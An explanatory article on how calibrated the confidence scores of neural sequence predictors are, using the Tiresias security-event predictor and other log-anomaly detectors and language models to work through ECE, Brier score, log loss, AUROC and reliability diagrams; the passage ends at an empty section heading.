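# Confidence scores of neural sequence predictors: why low scores are rare and whether high ones can be trusted

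## What is a confidence score, and when is it calibrated?

A neural sequence predictor is a network trained to predict the next item in a series from the items before it. The items may be words, as in a language model, or alerts from a security product. The network assigns a probability to every possible next item and predicts the most probable one. The probability of that item is the confidence score. People and software use this score to decide how to act. For example, a security system might block a connection automatically at 0.95 but send the same case to an analyst at 0.60.

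A rule like that assumes that guesses scored 0.95 are right about 95 times in 100, and that doubtful guesses get lower scores than safe ones. Either assumption can fail while the other holds. In many networks, most scores are close to one, for wrong guesses as well as right ones. Judging whether this is a fault requires a few definitions, most of which come from weather forecasting and are older than neural networks.

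### From a sequence of events to a score

*Tiresias* (Shen, Mariconti and colleagues, 2018) describes a system of the same name that predicts the next security event on a computer. The data came from a Symantec intrusion prevention product, which recorded 4,495 kinds of event over 27 days. The input is the list of events already seen on one machine. A recurrent neural network processes the list one event at a time, carrying a running summary forward, and produces a raw number, called a logit, for each kind of event. Logits can be positive or negative and of any size.

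A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one. For K possible events with logits z(1) to z(K), the probability of event k is

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(K))]

Here is the calculation for an invented case with only four possible events.

| Possible next event | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
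|---|---|---|---|
| Login with a default password | 3.8 | 44.70 | 0.90 |
| Directory traversal on a web server | 0.9 | 2.46 | 0.05 |
| Exploit against Apache Struts | 0.4 | 1.49 | 0.03 |
| File download through WordPress | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

The guess is the default-password login and the confidence score is 0.90. Only the gaps between logits matter, since adding the same amount to all four changes nothing. The gaps act exponentially, though. One more point on the leading logit lifts the score from 0.90 to 0.96, and one point less drops it to 0.77. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, blamed this fast growth for many of the high scores that networks give to wrong guesses. (Why training pushes the logits so far apart is a separate matter, taken up later.)

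The largest of K softmax probabilities cannot be smaller than 1/K, so a confidence score is never below 0.5 with two options or below 0.25 with four. With 4,495 kinds of event, the minimum is about 0.0002, so softmax allows a system like Tiresias to give its best guess a probability well under one half. If the other 4,494 events all had a logit of zero, the leading event would need a logit of 8.4 to reach 0.5.

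### The probability of the actual event

Suppose the WordPress download happens next in the invented case. The guess was wrong, but its confidence score was still 0.90. The predicted probability of the download was 0.02.

The two numbers are equal when the guess is right. When it is wrong, they can be far apart, because the actual event is one of those sharing the remaining probability, here 0.10 among three events. The actual event behind a wrong guess therefore never has a probability above 0.5. Even for the same predictor on the same day, a histogram of confidence scores may look very different from a histogram of the probabilities of actual events, because only the second includes values near zero. Anyone who reports "the predicted probability" has to specify which event it belongs to.

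### Calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave the definition that most work on neural networks now uses. A predictor is calibrated if, for every score c,

P(the guess is right | the confidence score is c) = c

If a predictor is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 guesses it scores 0.8 should be right. It is overconfident at that score if only 60 are right, and underconfident if 95 are.

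The definition applies to groups of guesses and not to any single answer, as Brom (2026) points out in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*. The wrong guess at 0.90 above is not evidence of bad calibration, because one in ten guesses with that score should be wrong. Lane (2025) notes in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that a single guess scored 0.7 always misses its outcome, by 0.3 if it is right and 0.7 if it is wrong, but ten such guesses are perfectly calibrated if seven are right.

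This kind of calibration also concerns only the top probability. Lane calls it the most common form. It is the only form anyone can check when a system outputs only its best guess and that guess's score. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) warn in *Classifier Calibration* that it is much weaker than calibration of the whole distribution. Suppose a predictor repeatedly gives 0.80 to a login, 0.15 to a directory traversal and 0.05 to an exploit. If logins follow 80% of the time and exploits the other 20%, its confidence scores are calibrated, but exploits are four times as likely as it predicts, which would mislead a defender who cares mostly about exploits.

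### A reliability diagram, worked by hand

One checks calibration by sorting past guesses by score and counting how many in each group were right. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a 1920 table in which the meteorologist Cleve Hallenbeck sorted 123 rain forecasts into probability bands. Rain followed eight (53%) of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, so his forecasts in that band were slightly too low.

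The next table does the same for 100 invented guesses by a sequence predictor.

| Range of scores | Guesses | Average score | Right | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.4 | 5 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 10 | 0.50 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 20 | 0.70 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 65 | 0.94 | 52 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.091 |

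A reliability diagram plots the share of guesses that are right (vertical) against their average score (horizontal) in each bin. This one has four points: (0.30, 0.40), (0.50, 0.50), (0.70, 0.65) and (0.94, 0.80). Calibrated scores lie on the diagonal. The rightmost point is well below it, which indicates overconfidence. Lane advises placing each point at the average score of its bin. Placing the rightmost point at the middle of its bin, 0.90, would make the gap look like 0.10 instead of 0.14. Guo and colleagues add that the diagram does not show how many guesses each point represents, which matters a lot here because 65 of the 100 guesses are in one bin. A histogram of the scores beside the diagram would show these counts.

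The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. One takes the gap in each bin, ignores its sign, weights it by the bin's share of all guesses and adds up:

ECE = sum over bins of (guesses in bin / all guesses) × |share right − average score|

For the table this gives 0.005 + 0.000 + 0.010 + 0.091 = 0.106, so the scores miss the observed frequencies by about eleven percentage points on average. The difference between the average score (0.816) and the overall share right (0.72) is slightly smaller, 0.096, because underconfidence in the lowest bin cancels some of the overconfidence in higher bins. The ECE depends on the choice of bin boundaries and is especially unreliable when nearly all scores fall into one bin, as a later section discusses.

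The result for the lowest bin is also somewhat unreliable, because the bin holds only five guesses. If one more of them had been correct, the share of correct guesses would have risen from 0.40 to 0.60.

### Log loss and the Brier score

Two other measures need no bins because they are computed separately for each prediction. One is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the event that happened. In the four-event example, it is 0.11 if the default-password login happens (probability 0.90) and 3.91 if the WordPress download does (probability 0.02). If a predictor gives zero probability to an event that then happens, the loss is infinite. Log loss, also called cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood, is the usual training penalty for neural networks, and Shen and colleagues trained Tiresias on it.

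The Brier score comes from the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, designed it so that forecasters could not improve their score by stating probabilities they did not believe. It is the sum, over all possible events, of the squared difference between the event's probability and its outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not). It ranges from 0 for a certain and correct forecast to 2 for a certain and wrong one. In the four-event example, it is 0.01 if the guess is right and 1.77 if the WordPress download happens. Many later authors use half this quantity.

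Both measures are lowest on average when the predictor gives the true probability. Suppose that in some recurring situation an event follows 70% of the time, and a predictor always gives it the probability q. Its expected log loss is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). Setting the derivative, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), to zero gives q = 0.7. The expected Brier score is also lowest at q = 0.7. Some sensible-looking penalties lack this property, such as the absolute difference between the probability and the outcome, shown in the last column.

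| Probability given (true frequency 0.7) | Expected log loss | Expected Brier score | Expected absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 | 0.59 | 0.30 |

If forecasts are scored by their absolute difference from the outcome, the best policy is to exaggerate and claim certainty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a measure strictly proper if the true distribution is the only forecast with the best expected result. Log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper.

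A network trained on log loss does not necessarily have calibrated scores. Log loss is proper, meaning that predicting the true probabilities minimizes it on average, but Brom cautions that this is a property of the training objective and guarantees nothing about the trained network. A network fitted to a finite set of examples may not predict the true probabilities for new ones.

### Discrimination

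Calibrated scores can still be of little use. A predictor that gives every guess a score of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its scores don't help anyone decide which guesses to doubt. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the same example with 0.6. Brier had already seen the problem in 1950, in a paper with ten actual rain forecasts that earned a score of 0.19. It rained three times out of ten, so a forecaster who always gave 0.3 would have matched the frequency exactly but earned a much worse score of 0.42.

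The constant predictor lacks discrimination, the ability of scores to separate right guesses from wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) explain it as a bet that, when one right guess and one wrong guess are drawn at random, the right one has the higher score. The AUROC is the share of such bets one would win, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means that every right guess scores higher than every wrong one.

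The table compares the constant predictor with another that is also right on 80 guesses out of 100 but uses two scores. For log loss and the Brier score, the event to predict is "the guess is right".

| | Constant predictor | Two-score predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 100 guesses at 0.80 | 50 at 0.98, 50 at 0.62 |
| Right guesses | 80 | 49 + 31 = 80 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Log loss | 0.50 | 0.38 |
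| Brier score | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.78 |

To compute the AUROC of the two-score predictor, pair each of the 80 right guesses with each of the 20 wrong ones, which gives 1,600 pairs. The right guess has the higher score in 49 × 19 = 931 pairs and ties in 638. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (931 + 319) / 1,600 = 0.78. An analyst with time to review 50 guesses could check the low-scoring half and find 19 of the 20 errors. With the constant predictor, the analyst would have to pick 50 guesses at random and would find ten errors on average. Log loss and the Brier score distinguish the two predictors because they depend on both calibration and discrimination, but the ECE does not distinguish them.

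The reverse case, in which the scores are poorly calibrated but still rank predictions usefully, matters more when scores pile up near one. Suppose the same predictor gave 0.999 where it had given 0.98, and 0.95 where it had given 0.62. Every score is now above 0.9, and the ECE rises to 0.17. The AUROC is still 0.78 because, as Sarfati and colleagues note, it depends only on the order of the scores. An analyst who reviews the lower-scoring half still finds 19 of the 20 errors, provided the software shows enough decimal places and nobody reads 0.95 as a 95% chance of being correct.

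Real networks behave much like this. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes with an error rate of 5%. Its wrong guesses had an average score of 0.80, high enough to look fairly safe, but the AUROC was 0.93. On handwritten digits, the wrong guesses averaged 0.86 and the AUROC was 0.97. Improving calibration can even reduce discrimination. Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2021), in *Unified Evaluation Of Neural Network Calibration & Refinement*, trained an image network on a 100-class task with slightly softened target labels instead of all-or-nothing ones. The ECE fell from 0.19 to 0.06, but the AUROC also fell, from 0.85 to 0.81.

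The AUROCs of current systems vary with the task. Brom measured values between 0.80 and 0.96 for models that choose among options supplied by the caller. Yona and colleagues found that published values for language models answering factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. At an AUROC of 0.75, ignoring ties, a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one a quarter of the time.

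## What did the security-event predictor Tiresias show about its own scores?

Shen and colleagues wanted Tiresias to predict the exact event that would come next, whereas earlier forecasting systems mostly gave yes-or-no answers, such as whether a company would suffer a data breach. Confidence scores were a side issue, and the one short passage about them reports that almost no guess, right or wrong, scored below 0.5. How strange that is depends on how difficult the task was and how often the guesses were right.

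### The task, the data and the network

Symantec's product records an event when activity on a machine or its network matches a known signature. Machines whose owners had agreed to share data reported 3.4 billion events on 27 days between November 2017 and February 2018. On an average day, about 740,000 machines sent 131 million events, or roughly 176 each.

The order of events is irregular even within a single attack. Shen and colleagues describe three machines that faced the same coordinated attack on Apache web servers. An attempt to upload a malicious expression came just before a directory traversal on one machine and just before a WordPress file download on another. Attack scripts branch depending on what they find on the victim machine, and alerts from unrelated attacks appear between the events of a single attack. Some next events should therefore be hard for any predictor to get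 right.

Tiresias has a single recurrent layer with 128 units. The layer has four parallel sets of memory cells instead of the usual one, and it uses only one set at each step. This design is meant to stop stray alerts from disturbing the prediction. The input can be of any length, so in principle the network can use a machine's entire event history.

The researchers used 80% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. After 100 passes through the training data, they used the validation set to pick the best version of the network. No machine contributed to more than one set, so the network could not succeed by memorizing the history of a test machine. The training data may still have contained nearly identical histories, because one automated attack can hit thousands of machines. In the main test, the researchers hid the last event on each of 14,396 machines and compared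 it with the network's prediction.

### How often the guesses were right

Shen and colleagues report precision, by which they mean the share of predictions that were right. They compared Tiresias with three simpler statistical sequence models: a Markov chain, which predicts from the last event alone; a 3-gram model, which predicts from the last two; and a spectral learning model. They trained and tested all four methods on data from the same day.

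| Test date | Tiresias | 3-gram model | Markov chain | Spectral learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Nov | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| 2 Nov | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| 3 Nov | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| 4 Nov | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| 5 Nov | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.02 |

The last event alone is enough to guess correctly more than half the time, so the task is easier than it seems from the 4,495 options. Tiresias still made fewer than half as many errors as the Markov chain.

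Precision depended heavily on the test date. In tests on later days, it ranged from 0.74 on 16 November to about 0.93 in January and February 2018. Training on a week of data instead of a day made almost no difference. The largest lasting change came in December, when the precision of the unaltered November networks rose from about 0.83 on the 8th to 0.90 on the 23rd. Between those dates, one of the three most common alerts, for the DoublePulsar backdoor, became about ten times rarer. The researchers think software patches are the most likely reason.

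The network trained on 3 November was right 74% of the time on 16 November and 93% of the time on 8 February. Its scores could be calibrated on both days only if their average also rose by 19 percentage points. The paper contains no average scores for any date.

### Two curves with almost nothing below 0.5

The researchers examined the scores to find out whether Tiresias used its long-term memory, meaning all or much of the sequence, or only the last few events. The weights of a recurrent network are hard to interpret, so they studied Tiresias's right and wrong predictions instead.

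Shen and colleagues plotted the scores of right and wrong guesses in separate graphs. Both curves are cumulative, so the height at 0.7, for example, is the number of guesses that scored at least 0.7. A lack of low scores therefore appears as a flat stretch on the left. If 10 out of 1,000 wrong guesses scored below 0.5, the curve would start at 1,000 and still be at 990 when it reached 0.5. They describe both distributions as very skewed, with a "negligible number" of events below 0.5, but give no exact count. The vertical axis goes up to 16,000 for right guesses and 1,600 for wrong ones, which suggests that the data came from a day with a precision of around 0.9.

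When Tiresias was wrong, it had usually given more than half of the probability to an event that did not happen, leaving the rest for the other 4,494 events. Most of the probabilities in the paper's graph of wrong guesses are above 0.5. These must be the probabilities of the guessed events, because the actual event behind a wrong guess never gets more than 0.5.

Softmax does not force this result, and some situations should produce low scores. Shellshock, a family of flaws in the Unix program Bash, has six signatures in Symantec's product. In one case, Tiresias predicted a second attempt to exploit the same Shellshock flaw, but the attacker tried a different one. If another Shellshock attempt were certain but all six signatures were equally likely, a predictor should give each a probability of about 0.17. However, only about 3.5% of the wrong predictions were near misses like this one, matching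 the actual event in every category the researchers used, such as severity, type of attack and targeted software.

One could draw a rough reliability diagram from the two curves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 9,000 right and 900 wrong guesses scored at least 0.8, and that 8,000 right and 500 wrong ones scored at least 0.9. Then 1,000 right and 400 wrong guesses scored between 0.8 and 0.9, so 71% of the guesses in that range were right, which would indicate overconfidence. Shen and colleagues did not do this calculation, and their paper has no reliability diagram, ECE or comparison of the average score with the precision. The skew alone does not show whether the scores were too high, because a predictor that is right nine times out of ten should give mostly high scores.

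### Scores and the events that came before

To continue the search for long-term memory, the researchers compared the scores with how often the guessed event had followed the same events elsewhere in the data. For each guess, they took the events just before it, from the last two up to the last nine, and found other places where those events occurred in the same order. They then calculated the share of those places where the guessed event came next. If three particular alerts occurred in a row 200 times and the guessed event followed 150 times, the share is 75%. They plotted the average share against the score, starting the score axis at 0.5 because so few guesses scored less.

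When Tiresias predicted correctly, a context of fewer than five events could often be followed by several different events. Longer contexts were closer to unique, and the predicted event usually followed them. When Tiresias predicted wrongly with a score not far above 0.5, the predicted event had rarely followed the same context. The researchers concluded that Tiresias seems to rely more on long-term than short-term memory.

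This is weak evidence for that conclusion. A run of nine alerts may occur only once in the data. If the prediction was right that time, the share is 100%, even if the network used only the last two alerts. The comparison with the Markov chain and the 3-gram model is better evidence that a longer history helps, although those models also differ from Tiresias in other ways.

These plots also come closest to a test of calibration, since they compare scores with frequencies. But they average right and wrong guesses separately, whereas calibration depends on what share of the guesses at a given score are right. The frequencies also depend on at most nine events, while the score can depend on many more.

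### What Tiresias did with its scores

In a demonstration on two machines, Shen and colleagues had Tiresias predict a multi-step attack one event at a time, giving it the actual event after each guess. In their figure, correct guesses are green if they scored above 0.5 and orange, or "borderline", if they scored lower. All wrong guesses are red, so a reader cannot distinguish an error at 0.55 from one at 0.99. The 0.5 threshold is used only for this labelling, and no defensive action depends on it. On the second machine, Tiresias failed twice to predict a certain event, then predicted it correctly with a borderline score, and later with a high one.

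The system also has a monitor that tracks precision and related measures and starts retraining the network, which takes about ten hours, if precision falls below a threshold. It can track precision because the next event soon shows whether the guess was right. Precision on 16 November, for instance, was on average 6.9% lower than on 8 November, which the researchers give as the kind of drop that could alert an operator to a change.

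The monitor doesn't use the scores. It would detect a fall in precision from 0.83 to 0.74, but it wouldn't show whether the average score had also fallen. An operator who acts only on guesses scored above 0.95 would need to know that. Comparing the average score with precision would take very little extra work, because the system already has a score and an outcome for every guess.

### Low scores in a study of insider threats

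A recurrent network trained on security events can also produce very low scores. In *Detecting the Insider's Threat with Long Short Term Memory (LSTM) Neural Networks*, Lopez and Sartipi (2020) used login records that Los Alamos National Laboratory collected over 58 days, including simulated attacks by a "red team". Each event is a login by a user from one computer to another. The researchers trained a separate network for each user to predict the next login from the previous 30. One user had 182 different kinds of login and another had 812.

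They sorted the predictions into four cases by score and correctness:

| | Right guess | Wrong guess |
|---|---|---|
| **High score** | Expected from a network that works well. Of no use for finding attacks. | The network strongly expected a different login. Possible sign of an attack. |
| **Low score** | "Does not happen often." Of no use for finding attacks. | The network could not place the login. Possible sign of an attack. |

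Lopez and Sartipi do not define "high" and "low" or count the guesses in each case, but they list the ten lowest-scored guesses for each of these two users. All 20 guesses were wrong, with scores from 0.011 to 0.025. Seven of the actual logins were red-team attacks.

Low-scored right guesses are uncommon here because the 20 scores add up to only 0.33. If the scores were calibrated, the expected number of right guesses would be 0.33, and the most likely number would be zero. Any reasonable predictor is usually wrong when its score is very low. The Tiresias result is different because almost no guesses, right or wrong, had low scores.

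The difference in difficulty may explain part of this. The login networks reached an accuracy of only about 50% in training, well below the precision of Tiresias. For the user with 182 kinds of login, the lowest score was 0.013, not far above the lowest possible, 0.0055. But ten guesses are a tiny part of the roughly 11,000 that the researchers tested for the other user, and we can't tell from the lists how many of the rest scored below 0.5.

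### Does the pattern appear in later systems?

The usual ways of testing event predictors tend to hide how high or low the scores are. According to *Cerberus* (2022), a study of how to train such predictors without collecting all the data in one place, two other well-known systems, DeepLog and DeepCASE, count a prediction as correct if the actual event is among the K most probable ones. This test depends only on the order of the probabilities, so a best guess with a score of 0.99 counts the same as one with a score of 0.09.

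DeepCASE does use a probability to make decisions. It predicts each alert from the ones before it and groups similar sequences, so that an analyst can label a whole group at once. It leaves an alert to the analyst if the type of alert is new, if the sequence resembles no known group, or if the probability it gave the actual event is below a confidence threshold. That probability can be close to zero even when all confidence scores are close to one. Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance*, tested DeepCASE again on 24.4 million alerts from a security operations centre, a team that monitors networks for attacks. On four versions of the data, the best threshold they found was 0.05, the lowest value they allowed, so an even lower one might have worked better. A cut-off of 0.5 would clearly be a poor default for this kind of probability, but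 the best threshold doesn't show how the probabilities are distributed, as a histogram would.

More direct evidence comes from systems that classify log entries as normal or abnormal instead of predicting the next one. Li, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Too Sure to Be Safe*, tested five such detectors on logs from four supercomputers. They calculated the average confidence score of the wrong guesses:

| Detector | BGL | Spirit | Liberty | Thunderbird |
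|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCNN | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| LogRobust | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| LightLog | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| NeuralLog | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| GPT-2 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In 15 of the 20 combinations, the average score is above 0.9. No score falls below 0.5 because there are only two options and the chosen one has the higher score. The concentration near one is still striking, because these are all errors. The most harmful errors, abnormal entries that a detector took for normal, often had scores above 0.9, while false alarms tended to score much lower.

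When Li and colleagues gave a detector 30 log entries instead of 5, the average score of its wrong guesses fell slightly, from 0.98 to 0.90, but the ECE rose from 0.13 to 0.17. In a test with networks that were right more than 99.9% of the time, the average score of the wrong guesses rose from 0.90 to nearly 0.99 as the networks grew. The ECE stayed extremely small because the errors, fewer than one guess in 1,000, hardly affected it. The researchers regard these errors as overconfident. However, a perfectly calibrated detector can also give its errors high scores. If it gives every guess 0.999 and is right 999 times in 1,000, its one error also has a score of 0.999.

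Not every recent system has this pattern. *Semantic Multi-Agent Intrusion Detection for IoT* (2026) describes a detector for connected devices whose average confidence was 0.91 when it was right and 0.73 when it was wrong, with an ECE of 0.041. Its confidence score measures how much several stages of reasoning agree, so the type of score may explain the contrast with Tiresias as much as the quality of the system does.

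*Toward Autonomous and Efficient Cybersecurity* (2025) presents an intrusion detector based on decision trees, with an average confidence of 99.58% on one dataset. Its developers selected the model partly for high average confidence. The ECE was 0.02%. Since the ECE is never smaller than the gap between average score and accuracy, the detector must have been right in 99.56% to 99.60% of cases. Its scores were heavily skewed toward 100%, but on average they closely matched its accuracy.

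## Does a shortage of low scores mean the predictor is miscalibrated?

A shortage of low scores does not by itself mean the predictor is miscalibrated, because a well-calibrated predictor that is usually right gives mostly high scores, even to most of its few errors. The shortage proves overconfidence only when the predictor is often wrong. If hardly any scores are below 0.5, the average score cannot be much below 0.5, so an accuracy of 35% would prove overconfidence. Tiresias was right far more often than that, so whether its scores were too high depends on how they were spread between 0.5 and 1.

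### Right and wrong guesses in a calibrated predictor

Let f(c) be the share of all guesses that have the score c, and let a be the accuracy, the share of all guesses that are right. In a calibrated predictor, a fraction c of the guesses with score c are right, and these make up c · f(c) of all guesses. Dividing by a gives their share of the right guesses:

share of right guesses with score c = c · f(c) / a

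The remaining fraction, 1 − c, are wrong, so

share of wrong guesses with score c = (1 − c) · f(c) / (1 − a)

Both formulas contain f(c), so if almost no guesses score below 0.5, almost no right guesses and few wrong guesses do. The factor 1 − c shifts wrong guesses towards low scores, but only to a limited extent, because it lies between 0.5 and 1 for scores below 0.5. If a calibrated predictor is right 90% of the time and scores one guess in 1,000 below 0.5, between 0.5% and 1% of its wrong guesses score below 0.5, which would be too few to see in most histograms.

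The formulas lead to two tests. The sum of c · f(c) over all scores is the average score. In a calibrated predictor, this sum is also the share of guesses that are right, so the average score must equal the accuracy. Guo and colleagues marked both numbers on histograms of scores from two image networks. The two were nearly equal for a 5-layer network of a 1998 design, but the average score was well above the accuracy for a 110-layer network of a 2016 design. A miscalibrated predictor can still pass this test, because scores that are too low in one range can offset scores that are too high in another.

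The other test checks the error rate at each score separately. If the predictor is calibrated, about one in five guesses at 0.8 should be wrong, one in 100 at 0.99 and one in 1,000 at 0.999. The share of wrong guesses falls as the score approaches one, but their number can still rise. A calibrated predictor with 100 guesses at 0.8 and 9,000 at 0.99 would make about 20 errors at the lower score and 90 at the higher.

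If a paper reports only the accuracy and the average score of the wrong guesses, readers can still check whether that average exceeds the accuracy. If it does, the predictor is not calibrated. A calibrated predictor's average score over all guesses equals its accuracy, and its wrong guesses cannot average higher than that because the factor 1 − c gives extra weight to low scores. A predictor can stay within this limit and still be overconfident. The photograph classifier that Hendrycks and Gimpel tested stays within it, and so do the largest log-anomaly networks of Li and colleagues, even though their rare errors have an average score of nearly 0.99.

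### Two predictors with the same few low scores

The next table shows two invented predictors that each make 10,000 guesses and use only four scores.

| Score | A: guesses | A: right | A: wrong | B: guesses | B: right | B: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 200 | 80 | 120 | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| 0.60 | 2,800 | 1,680 | 1,120 | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| 0.80 | 3,000 | 2,400 | 600 | 500 | 300 | 200 |
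| 0.99 | 4,000 | 3,960 | 40 | 9,000 | 7,590 | 1,410 |
| All | 10,000 | 8,120 | 1,880 | 10,000 | 8,120 | 1,880 |

A and B are both right 81.2% of the time. Each gives a score below 0.5 to 2% of all its guesses and to 6.4% of its wrong ones (120 out of 1,880). Someone who knew only these figures could not tell A from B.

A is calibrated, since the share of right guesses equals the score in every row. Its average score is 0.812, the same as its accuracy. B has an average score of 0.957. If B were calibrated, its guesses at 0.99 would include 90 errors, but they include 1,410. The ECE is based on the gap in each row between the number of right guesses and the number that the scores imply. B falls short by 0, 30, 100 and 1,320, a total of 1,450 in 10,000 guesses, so its ECE is 0.145.

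B also fails the quick check. Its wrong guesses average a score of 0.90, well above its accuracy, while A's wrong guesses average 0.66. B's scores are also worse at separating right guesses from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59 against 0.80 for A.

### From two histograms to a reliability diagram

The sentence in which Shen and colleagues report a negligible number of scores below 0.5 fits a predictor like A and one like B. The counts behind their two graphs could decide between them. In the same cumulative form, A and B would look like this:

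| Score at least | A: right | A: wrong | B: right | B: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,120 | 1,880 | 8,120 | 1,880 |
| 0.5 | 8,040 | 1,760 | 8,040 | 1,760 |
| 0.7 | 6,360 | 640 | 7,890 | 1,610 |
| 0.9 | 3,960 | 40 | 7,590 | 1,410 |

The curves are identical at 0.5 and very different at 0.9. Subtracting neighbouring rows gives the counts in each range. Between 0.7 and 0.9, B has 300 right guesses and 200 wrong ones, so 60% are right. Doing this for every range gives the heights of the points in the reliability diagram, which are 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.99 for A and 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.84 for B.

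The horizontal positions are less certain, because a histogram does not show the average score within a range. B's guesses in the top range have an average score somewhere from 0.9 to 1, but only 84% of them are right, so they are overconfident wherever the average lies. With these ranges, we can conclude only that the ECE for the whole diagram is at least 0.056. If the top range started at 0.98 instead of 0.9, we could conclude from the same data that the ECE is at least 0.128. The ranges near one should therefore be narrow when scores are skewed.

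Some papers plot percentages instead of counts, which makes the two histograms equal in area and hides how rare errors are. One then needs the accuracy as well. If a range contains a share r of the right guesses and a share w of the wrong ones, the share of its guesses that are right is

a · r / [a · r + (1 − a) · w]

The top range contains 93.5% of B's correct predictions and 75% of B's wrong ones. With an accuracy of 0.812, the formula again gives 0.84.

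For Tiresias, the right-hand end of the wrong-guess curve would be the most informative part. Suppose, for illustration, that 12,000 right guesses scored at least 0.99. A calibrated predictor should then have at most about 120 wrong guesses in that range. If Tiresias had several hundred, it was overconfident. If the curve was close to zero there, its highest scores were probably sound.

A single plot can show everything these checks require. The diagrams in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of language models, show a reliability curve above overlaid histograms of the scores of right and wrong answers. A cross marks the average score and the accuracy, so a reader can see at once whether they match.

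### What the ECE measures when scores hardly vary

Reporting only the ECE is much more common, but it can mislead when scores are skewed. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on mathematical word problems. One of its confidence scores is the average probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the final answer. These are the results for Qwen3-8B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, on three sets of problems. The Brier score here is the version that runs from 0 to 1.

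| Problems | Accuracy | ECE | Largest gap in any bin | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 0.972 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| GSM8K | 0.958 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| GSMHard | 0.810 | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.190 |

In every row, all three measures equal the error rate. This happens when practically every score is 1, because the gap between score and outcome is then 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong answer, and squaring changes neither. The model's scores were near 1 on both SVAMP and GSMHard, and its ECE is almost seven times higher on GSMHard only because GSMHard is harder.

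*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that when accuracy is high, a uniformly confident predictor gets a deceptively low ECE. The ECE of 0.042 is an example, although it would normally pass for good calibration. The problem is easier to notice when accuracy is low. Llama-3.1-8B, another model that Ma and colleagues tested, answered only 35% of the GSMHard problems correctly and had an ECE of 0.62.

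The ECE for Qwen3-8B-Thinking on GSM8K was also 0.042 with 20 or 30 bins instead of ten. More bins make no difference if nearly all the scores are still in the last one, so this agreement doesn't show that the measurement is robust. Whenever no bin is underconfident, the ECE is the average score minus the accuracy, however one draws the bins. For predictor B, that is 0.957 − 0.812 = 0.145. Singh and colleagues use the same identity to derive a relation between ECE and AUROC, assuming a single bin and an overconfident network.

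Dependence on accuracy also distorts comparisons between models. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) works out the simplest case, a model that gives every answer the same score q. A share a of the answers are right and each adds (1 − q)² to the Brier score, while the others each add q², so the average is

a(1 − q)² + (1 − a)q² = q² + a(1 − 2q)

If a model gives every prediction a confidence of q = 0.99, its Brier score is 0.29 at 70% accuracy and 0.05 at 95%. The more accurate model looks far better calibrated, though its confidence scores are the same and no more informative.

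If the scores all equal the average accuracy instead of 1, the ECE is even lower. *JUCAL* (2026) describes how to achieve this by replacing the score of every guess with the model's overall accuracy. For predictor B, this gives every guess a score of 0.812, like the constant predictor described earlier. The ECE drops from 0.145 to zero, and the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.50.

The scores of many language models collapse into a narrow range, according to *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026). If that range includes the average accuracy, the ECE can be low even though no threshold on the scores would be useful. The paper therefore shows a calibration plot alongside each ECE.

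*Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) describes an alternative measure, MacroCE, on which a constant score cannot do well. MacroCE averages the errors of right and wrong guesses separately, then takes the mean of the two. A constant score q is off by 1 − q for right guesses and by q for wrong ones, so the result is always 0.5. But MacroCE also penalizes scores that accurately reflect uncertainty. Predictor A, which is perfectly calibrated, gets 0.41, not much better than a constant score.

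### How bins hide errors and add noise

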